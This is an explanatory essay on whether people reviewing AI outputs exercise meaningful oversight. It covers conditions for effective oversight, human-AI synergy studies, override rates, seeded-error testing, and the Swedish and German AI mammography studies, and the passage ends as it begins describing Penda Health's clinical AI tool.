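# Whether human-AI collaboration preserves meaningful human oversight

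## What makes human oversight of an AI meaningful

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person watches an AI system and can correct or stop it. Organisations that use AI for consequential decisions often present it as their safeguard against the system's mistakes. Some laws require it, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

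In practice, human oversight often consists of an expert approving or changing an AI's recommendation. For example, a radiologist opens a scan of a patient's head on which an AI tool has highlighted one region and given a probability of bleeding inside the skull. The radiologist looks at the image, approves the finding and opens the next scan. Usually the tool is right and approving its finding does no harm. The radiologist's review is meant to catch the cases where the tool is wrong, and it works only if the radiologist notices the error and changes the finding.

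Oversight is meaningful when the person can notice the AI's errors, has the power and time to act on them, and does so often enough to improve outcomes. It is nominal when the person approves the AI's output but has little effect on it. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart, since a qualified person signs the decision either way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which uses a head-scan tool as one of its examples, judges oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Few organisations that promise a "human in the loop" offer evidence that they meet this demanding standard. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes its name from the habit of using that phrase to reassure people without showing what the human changes.

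### Approving, monitoring and reviewing in aggregate

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions from which people can oversee an AI. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The radiologist with the button is in the loop. A colleague who watches a screen of alerts and opens only the doubtful scans is on the loop, and a committee that reviews the tool's error rates every month and can withdraw it is over the loop.

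Having a person approve each decision gives the tightest control, but it is slow and tends to become rubber-stamping under a heavy caseload. Monitoring takes less effort per case but depends on the right cases coming to the person's attention. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a monitor may look at every output or only at samples. Aggregate review can reveal problems that no single case shows, such as a slow decline in accuracy or worse results for one group of patients, but it comes too late for a patient whose scan the tool has already misread. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend using several layers at once. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a system designer watches for declining performance and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining in response to patient reports.

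Wilson and colleagues object to applying the loop metaphor to the decision systems now in use. They accept it for systems that learn from repeated human feedback, and for remote-controlled machines, where an operator receives signals from the machine and sends instructions back. Most decision systems take in information from many places and issue a decision, with no such return path. The objection is fair, and the plain descriptions (approving, monitoring, reviewing in aggregate) convey just as much. They also make it easier to ask what the person in each position can do.

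### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions a person must meet to achieve it. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or what follows from its output. It fails when the stop button does not work.
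- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which intervention would help. It fails when a warning leaves the person a few seconds to find out what has gone wrong.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping attention on the task. It fails when watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that the person's mind wanders.
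- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. It fails when a racist overseer of a university admissions system deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour.

On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility. If an organisation gives a reviewer neither the time to understand a case nor the authority to change it, the reviewer is therefore not morally responsible for the outcome, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility.

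A measure that helps with one condition can damage another. For example, a reviewer who is held accountable for explaining each decision may pay closer attention. But Sterz and colleagues point out that if the organisation requires a written report only after an override, a reviewer who doubts an output may let it stand to avoid the paperwork. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a sensible remedy, which is to require a documented reason for agreement as well as for disagreement. Reviewers' intentions also depend partly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links all four conditions to the design of the work, on the reasoning that people who find the role stimulating and worthwhile are more likely to want to do it well.

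Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. Their conditions specify what a designer should provide, but an organisation can meet them on paper without learning whether its reviewers catch errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, with checklists at one extreme and observational studies at the other. A checklist confirms that there is a stop button and that somebody has warned the overseer about trusting the system too much. In an observational study, researchers watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. Such studies cost far more and require expertise to run, but only they provide direct evidence of whether oversight improves outcomes.

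### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers have run many experiments in which people work with an AI. In most of them, the AI gives its input and the person makes the final decision. Two comparisons matter in interpreting the results: whether the person does better with the AI than alone (augmentation), and whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone (synergy).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone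 (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines gains and losses. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI cannot tell which of its answers to reject. This hypothesis fits the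 results. The pattern is a problem for oversight because organisations tend to bring in an AI where they expect it to outperform their staff.

Wilson and colleagues go too far in reading the same result as a sign that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is relative to the AI alone, and people gained more from the AI when it outperformed them (g = 0.74). A better model can improve the final decisions even as the reviewer starts to make them worse than the AI's alone would be.

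Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis predate the spread of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative systems, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier set. The result hardly changed. Augmentation was g = 0.53. Across the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), and removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

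In the update, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which few experiments in the earlier analysis had tried. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger augmentation, whereas in 2024 they had made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as leads for new experiments, since the features overlap from study to study and were not randomly assigned. They also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers per stage. The main finding is more reliable because two separate bodies of research support it.

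The large augmentation effect does not prove that oversight works, because people can improve their scores by accepting the AI's answers without checking them. In the hotel review task, participants scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, an improvement of 14 percentage points. A participant who accepted every answer from the AI without reading a single review would have scored 73%, an improvement of 18 points. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a magazine article by researchers in the field, gives a medical example in which an imaginary tool called DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%. A doctor who signs whatever DocBot proposes will look ten percentage points more accurate than before.

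Testing whether a human reviewer adds anything requires comparing the reviewed decisions with those of the AI alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis provided this comparison. Even then, it is a limited test of oversight because it usually measures average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average might still be worth having if they catch the disastrous errors.

### Reliance and trust

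Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that it is most likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. This habit becomes stronger if nothing bad happens for a while. People also make the opposite error, overriding a machine that was right because they dislike it or are too confident in themselves. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

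Cognitive forcing encourages independent judgment by making people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. A judge who sees a "high risk" score before reading the file tends to notice the facts that agree with it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for themselves partly counters such effects but makes the system less popular with its users. The method depends on reviewers still being able to do the task unaided, an ability they may lose by relying on the machine (deskilling).

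Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude that is warranted when it matches evidence of how reliable the AI is in the setting where it is used. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) ties warranted trust to the ability to judge when to rely on a system's outputs and when to reject them. The presence of a reviewer is poor evidence of reliability, yet it affects people strongly. An In-Mind article cites a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with an AI when a human is involved, and warns that patients may trust DocBot's diagnoses more because a doctor approves them, even if the approval doesn't make them more accurate.

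Better evidence can come from a silent trial, in which an organisation runs an AI on live cases without using its outputs or showing them to the experts deciding those cases. The AI cannot sway the experts, so comparing its outputs with their decisions shows how often the two disagree under real conditions. The organisation still has to establish who was right in those disagreements, since experts err too. A silent trial also does not test how well a reviewer would oversee the AI. For example, it can show that a tool misses one bleed in twenty, but not whether a radiologist who sees the tool's answer would catch the missed bleed.

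Staged introduction gives an AI more independence in steps, each of which depends on results from the step before. A clinic might begin with a doctor approving every output, then move to checks on a sample, and later let the AI act alone in routine cases. Whether this preserves oversight depends on what the clinic counts as a good result. If it gives the AI more independence because doctors approved 99% of its outputs, it assumes that the doctors were checking them, when automation bias could have produced the same approval rate.

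### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, is not a direct measure of human control, although it looks like one and is the easiest figure for organisations to collect.

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and errs in 5% of them, making 500 errors and getting 9,500 cases right. A reviewer looks at every case and catches 40% of the errors, which removes 200, but also wrongly overrules 4% of the correct outputs, which adds 380. Review therefore raises the total from 500 errors to 680 (300 + 380). Yet the reviewer overrode 580 outputs, or 5.8% of all cases, which is slightly more than the AI's own error rate, so someone looking only at the override rate would think the reviewer was attentive.

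The calculation assumes that every override reverses the outcome, as it does when the choice is yes or no, so overruling a correct output always creates an error. It also assumes that all errors do equal harm. Without the second assumption, the review is worth having if each error the reviewer catches would have done more than 1.9 times the harm of each error the reviewer introduces (380 divided by 200). That is quite possible in the head-scan case, since a missed bleed may kill the patient while a false alarm may mean only a further examination.

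If a wrongful override does as much harm as an uncorrected AI error, review reduces total harm only when more than half of the overrides are right. For an AI with error rate e and a reviewer who catches a share h of its errors, this means the reviewer must wrongly override less than h × e / (1 − e) of the correct outputs. The reviewer has far less room for mistakes when the AI is more accurate. With e at 5% and h at 40%, the limit is about 2.1%. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer still catches 40% of the errors, the limit drops to about 0.4%, or one wrongful override in every 250 correct outputs.

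The override rate does not contain that information. The table compares three reviewers who each override 580 of the 10,000 outputs. The AI and its 500 errors are the same for all three.

| Reviewer | AI errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 200 | 380 | 5.8% | 680 |
| More discerning reviewer | 400 | 180 | 5.8% | 280 |
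| Reviewer who overrides at random | 29 | 551 | 5.8% | 1,022 |

The override rate depends on both how well a reviewer tells errors from correct outputs and how readily the reviewer intervenes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. The measure of discrimination is d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA), where H is the share of errors caught, FA is the share of correct items wrongly changed, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Random overriding gives a d′ of zero. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 1.5, which shows real skill, but intervenes too readily for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

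Suppose the same reviewer becomes more reluctant to overrule the AI, but no better at telling errors from correct outputs, and now wrongly overrules only 0.5% of correct outputs. In the standard version of the model, the catch rate then falls to about 14%. The reviewer catches 70 errors and introduces about 48, so the total drops from the AI's 500 to about 478. The override rate also falls, from 5.8% to 1.2%. A manager who watched only that figure would think the reviewer had stopped paying attention, even though the review had just started to reduce the total number of errors. The reduction is small, and a reviewer with this level of discernment could not do much better at any threshold for overruling the AI.

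A very low override rate can show that reviewers are missing errors if the AI's error rate is known. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they override, so if the AI is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, a reviewer who overrides 50 has caught at most a tenth of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, concludes that in the extreme case, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. A high override rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers have caught. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that frequent correction is not necessarily good oversight, and recommends that organisations examine the reasons for rejections, the time spent on reviews, and individual cases.

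The override rate in Spain's VioGén system reveals little about the quality of human oversight. VioGén scores the risk that a man who has abused a woman will hurt her again, and the score affects how much protection she receives. Police officers may overrule the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). That is an override rate of about 5%, close to the one in the example. Officers could be overruling the score when they should, or they could be mostly deferring to it and sometimes overruling it for bad reasons. In BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the criminologist Juan Jose Medina says that researchers have not done studies of how police officers use the tool. No one has independently audited the algorithm either, so the maximum number of errors officers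 could have caught is also unknown.

### Seeded errors

The share of errors that reviewers catch is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the errors they missed. One way to estimate it is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and see whether reviewers catch them. For example, a hospital might insert old scans with confirmed bleeds, labeled as if the AI tool had cleared them, count how many the radiologists correct, and withdraw each one before it can affect a patient's care.

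Security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage rarely see a real bomb, and people who search for very rare things become inclined to answer that nothing is there. For years, many airports have used software to project stored images of weapons and explosives onto the X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these projected threats. Under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum. The projections also give officers regular feedback and make threats less rare, which may improve detection. An organisation that plants errors in an AI's output to test its reviewers for one month and then stops should therefore not assume that the measured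 catch rate will last.

Seeded threats have to look real, because officers who learn to recognise the fakes may score well without being any better at finding a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate a sample of 600 images with projected threats. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in trays and 8% for those in bags. The corresponding mistake with an AI would be to seed crude blunders when the system's real errors are fluent and plausible.

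The hospital in the worked example needs to know how often reviewers wrongly override the AI, as well as how often they catch its errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that if a test scores only caught errors, a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting false alarms as well. For the radiologists, this means adding scans on which the tool's finding looks odd but is known to be correct. The test needs more of these scans than seeded errors. A hundred seeded errors would put a 40% catch rate within about ten percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes, but the hospital would need something like a thousand correct cases to tell a wrongful-override rate of 4% from the break-even rate of 2.1%. With both rates, and the AI's own error rate from a silent trial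 or an audit, the hospital can work out whether review removes more errors than it adds.

Few organisations outside aviation appear to test reviewers by planting flaws for them to find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies building the most advanced AI report the share of planted flaws that get past their automated monitors and then their human reviewers. According to the paper, no company has yet published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

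## Breast cancer screening in Sweden and Germany

Breast screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. At the 12 German sites that Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists recalled 42 of every 1,000 women for further tests and found cancer in 6. Like airport baggage officers, radiologists mostly look at images that don't contain what they are searching for.

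European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany the two work independently. If either finds the scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. Double reading is a form of oversight older than AI, in which radiologists check each other. It takes a lot of radiologists' time when they are in short supply, and it still misses cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 showing that about 70% of cancers were found at screening. Most of the others are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next one due. They tend to be more aggressive, and programmes use their number as a central measure of how well screening works.

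### How the Swedish trial used AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. Its software, Transpara, gives each mammogram a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads scans scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those scored 10, about one scan in ten. The software also marks suspicious areas on scans scored 8 to 10.

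The radiologists see the score and decide whether to recall the woman. According to the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the protocol limited this discretion for the 1% of scans with the highest risk. Radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

A radiologist reading a scan with a score of 3 therefore knows that the AI rated the risk as low and that no colleague will look at the scan. The low score could make the radiologist less careful, while being the only reader could have the opposite effect. MASAI measured the combined effect.

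### From past images to a randomised trial

Researchers first tested such systems on past mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they knew. In one test on Norwegian images, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), an AI gave its top score of 10 to 880 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If only one radiologist, instead of two, read the lower-scoring scans, a programme might miss some of the other 69 cancers. In 21 of those 69 cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer. If either radiologist was equally likely to be the only reader, single reading would have missed about 10 of the 949 cancers.

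Tests on past images have two weaknesses. If the AI finds a scan suspicious but the radiologists at the time did not, no doctor examined the woman further, so researchers often cannot tell whether the AI was right. The tests also cannot show how radiologists will behave when they can see the AI's score.

A silent trial can reveal further problems before the AI affects any patient. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes one for Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. After a test on 115,973 past mammograms, researchers ran the system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites. The live data differed enough from the past images that the team had to recalibrate the threshold at which the AI flags a scan.

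MASAI went further by letting the AI affect patients' care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did.

The protocol required a safety analysis once 80,000 women had joined. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported that radiologists had found 244 cancers with the AI and 203 without it, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women. The trial continued. This comparison was much more informative than the protocol's minimum for continuing, which was more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. That minimum was a weak safeguard, because the AI group could have met it while finding 40% fewer cancers than the control group.

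The trial's main question took longer to answer because interval cancers take time to appear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in The Lancet in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined. The table combines their results with counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

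| Measure | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

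The number of readings fell by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to just under 1.2.

### What the 12% difference shows

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and many reports of the trial led with that figure, but MASAI did not establish that the AI reduces interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20%, so the trial would succeed if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than under double reading. They were prepared to accept a possible increase of up to that size in return for a lower workload.

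The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the 20% margin, so the trial met its own criterion for success. But the interval also includes 1, meaning no difference, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about four times in ten if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.41). Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrongly reported that the trial had found "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

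If the true figure were 18% more interval cancers, that would mean about one extra for every 3,200 women screened. Whether a 44% cut in readings would justify that is a question of values and staffing rather than a statistical one. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer invasive tumours (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

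The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it came mainly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, sensitivity would still have been 78.4% with AI, compared with 73.8% without it.

Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the additional 65 may be cancers that the control group's next screening round will find, some may be chance, and some may be overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues report 68 of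 these with the AI and 45 without, although about half of the increase was high-grade disease. They also found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain all the extra cancers.

### The German study

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was more than four times as large as MASAI. It followed 461,818 women screened in Germany by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each chose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI support. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used that viewer.

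The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, influenced radiologists in two ways. It labelled more than half of the scans "normal" in the list waiting to be read. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then judged such a scan clear, an alert appeared, showing the suspicious area and prompting the radiologist to reconsider. Only the alert is a form of cognitive forcing, since the radiologist sees the "normal" label before opening the scan.

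After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. More than half of the increase in cancers found came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. These results make overdiagnosis a more serious concern here than in MASAI.

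The alerts account for much of the increase. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. Those reconsidered scans led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but this is true of a given cancer only if the other reader would also have judged the scan normal.

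Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI labelled normal, 30 seconds on scans with neither a label nor an alert, and 99 seconds on those the AI rated most suspicious. They may have read the scans labelled normal faster because those scans were clearly normal or because the label made them less careful. The researchers could not time readings in the control group, so they could not separate the two explanations.

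PRAIM's main weakness is that the radiologists' choices determined which group each woman was in. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked some useful features. As a result, the control group had a higher share of difficult scans, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each scan was to be in the AI group, given the pair of readers and the AI's label, and gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group.

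The results depend heavily on the correction. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the unadjusted recall rate was higher with the AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues found no sign of remaining bias when they ran several checks on their method, including one with a placebo in place of the AI. However, weighting can correct only for the factors it includes, and Vara employs some of the study's authors. MASAI is the stronger evidence that AI support increases detection, while PRAIM makes a similar gain plausible across many more radiologists and five makes of scanner.

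### Whether the radiologists corrected the AI

Both studies support the claim that a particular combination of software, radiologists and rules works at least as well as two radiologists. Neither study measured how often the radiologists corrected the AI's errors, so the results don't show whether they oversaw it effectively. In the AI group, MASAI changed the number of readers, the information they saw and the rules for recall together, and it had no group in which the AI worked alone. Radiologists who deferred to a good AI might have produced some of the same improvement.

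Swedish radiologists did not defer to the AI completely. It gave about a tenth of the scans a risk score of 10, yet they recalled only about 2% of the women. Recall was the default for the scans with the very highest risk, but The Hospitalist reports that by the interim analysis radiologists had recalled 189 of 490 such women, of whom 136 had cancer. They had overruled the AI's strongest warning in the other 301 cases, or 61%. German radiologists likewise rejected 1,156 alerts, 52% of those they saw.

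These override rates are high, so radiologists are probably not rubber-stamping the alerts. However, Eisemann and colleagues say it is unknown whether radiologists were right to reject those alerts or missed chances to find cancer early. They plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

There is less reason to be confident that radiologists catch cancers when the AI labels a scan normal. In PRAIM's AI group, they sometimes did, finding 20 cancers among 154,891 such scans (0.13 per 1,000). But the AI also classified the control group's scans, and radiologists there found 25 cancers among the 107,164 it labelled normal, a higher rate of 0.23 per 1,000.

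Automation bias would produce such a gap, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label "may exploit automation bias" to prevent needless recalls. But radiologists sent about 5% of these scans to a consensus conference in both groups, so the label did not make them raise fewer suspicions overall. The numbers of cancers are also small, and a radiologist who noticed something on a "normal" scan may have switched to the ordinary viewer to report it, which could have moved the case into the control group. The comparison is too weak to show whether the label caused automation bias, but it gives a reason to run a proper test.

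A direct test needs deliberately planted errors, such as the wrong mammogram ratings that radiologists saw in one laboratory study. Screening itself can also provide some evidence. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's results, and the researchers compared different combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. This suggests that an independent radiologist contributes something, but it cannot show how much of that contribution remains when the radiologist sees the AI's score first, as in MASAI.

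The MASAI researchers are now studying the question by running the same AI on the control group's scans, Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. They can then compare how radiologists with and without AI support handled scans of similar risk. If those with support missed more of the cancers that the AI gave low scores, that would be good evidence of automation bias.

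### Patient outcomes as the better test

A defender of these studies can reply that this misses the purpose of screening. Women who attend want any cancer found early and no unnecessary treatment. If AI-supported reading achieves that at least as well as two radiologists do, it matters little to them whether the radiologist corrected the AI or the AI corrected the radiologist.

The reply is strong, partly because checking an AI against expert judgement, the usual alternative, is flawed here. Double reading in MASAI's control group missed 93 of 355 cancers. A test of agreement with the radiologists would mark an AI wrong for flagging any of those 93. This could happen often, since *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of the interval cancers on past Norwegian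 images. Following women over time avoids the problem because the answer doesn't depend on the AI or the experts.

Interval cancers are an imperfect standard, however, because not all of them result from reading errors. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed three-dimensional mammograms from 46 cases. They judged that the original readers had missed 8 of the cancers and that 19 had left no visible sign. Deaths from breast cancer would be a more complete measure, but would take many more years to count.

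How radiologists use the AI also matters, even when outcomes are good. The AI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers on past images, yet the best estimate of the reduction in interval cancers in MASAI was only 12%. Part of the difference must come from the limits of the test, since a programme cannot recall every woman with a score of 10, and the AI sometimes marks the wrong spot. In the review of 46 interval cancers, it marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. Some of the difference may also come from radiologists dismissing correct warnings, but a trial that reports only the combined outcome cannot measure how much.

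The outcomes are also specific to the reading arrangements and software versions that produced them. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, and a study at Johns Hopkins Medicine found no significant change in detection or recall when they had AI assistance, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. In a Korean study, also with single readers, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and when MASAI's final results appeared, a newer version of Transpara than the one tested already existed.

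The MASAI trial justifies trusting the results of a programme that uses the same workflow with similar software and patients, and it does so better than any test of agreement with experts could. It gives much less reason to believe that a radiologist would notice if the AI began to fail, because the AI performed well throughout the trial. After a faulty update, the problem might take a year or two to show up in interval cancers, and the radiologist would be the main protection until then.

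### What screening programmes have done since

Many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI-supported screening when the final analysis appeared, according to Lund University. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* attributes adoption in Sweden and Denmark largely to staff shortages, and reports further randomised trials in Norway, Australia and the UK. Programmes that moved early knew that the AI increased detection and saved work, but not yet how it affected interval cancers. In a staged introduction, they would have had that result before adopting AI. An expert panel of the European Cancer Prevention Organization has since endorsed AI-supported reading, while noting that the 12% difference was not significant.

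The radiologist Wendie Berg told Diagnostic Imaging that "replacing a human double reader" is an excellent use of AI. Gommers told The ASCO Post, in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still reads every scan. Both descriptions are accurate, but for about nine scans in ten, a second radiologist no longer checks the first one's work.

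Leaving low-risk scans to the AI alone would be a much larger step. MASAI did not test it, and Gommers's remarks do not support it. Eisemann and colleagues estimated its effects by recalculating PRAIM's results as if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 57%. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group and detection 16.7% higher, almost the same as the 17.6% increase observed when radiologists read every scan.

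The loss is small because radiologists found only 20 cancers in those scans. They recalled 1,905 women to find them, or about 95 per cancer, compared with 7 across the whole AI group. A programme could reasonably decide either that finding 20 cancers justifies so many needless recalls or that it doesn't. But radiologists may be able to find more, since at the rate they achieved in the control group they would have found about 36. Radiologists who read these scans can also notice if the AI starts labelling cancers as normal, long before the interval cancers appear. A programme could keep some of that protection by having radiologists read only a random sample without seeing the AI's label, but the sample would have to be very large because so few of these scans contain cancer.

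## Clinics in Nairobi where the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician examines the patient and records a decision, and an AI then comments on it. In breast screening, by contrast, radiologists can see the AI's score before they decide whether to recall a woman.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and works without a doctor in the room. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes how clinical officer Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box advising Njeri to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and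 a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

### How AI Consult works

The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the software Penda's clinicians use for patient records. Penda and the software's supplier developed it using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, with advice from OpenAI.

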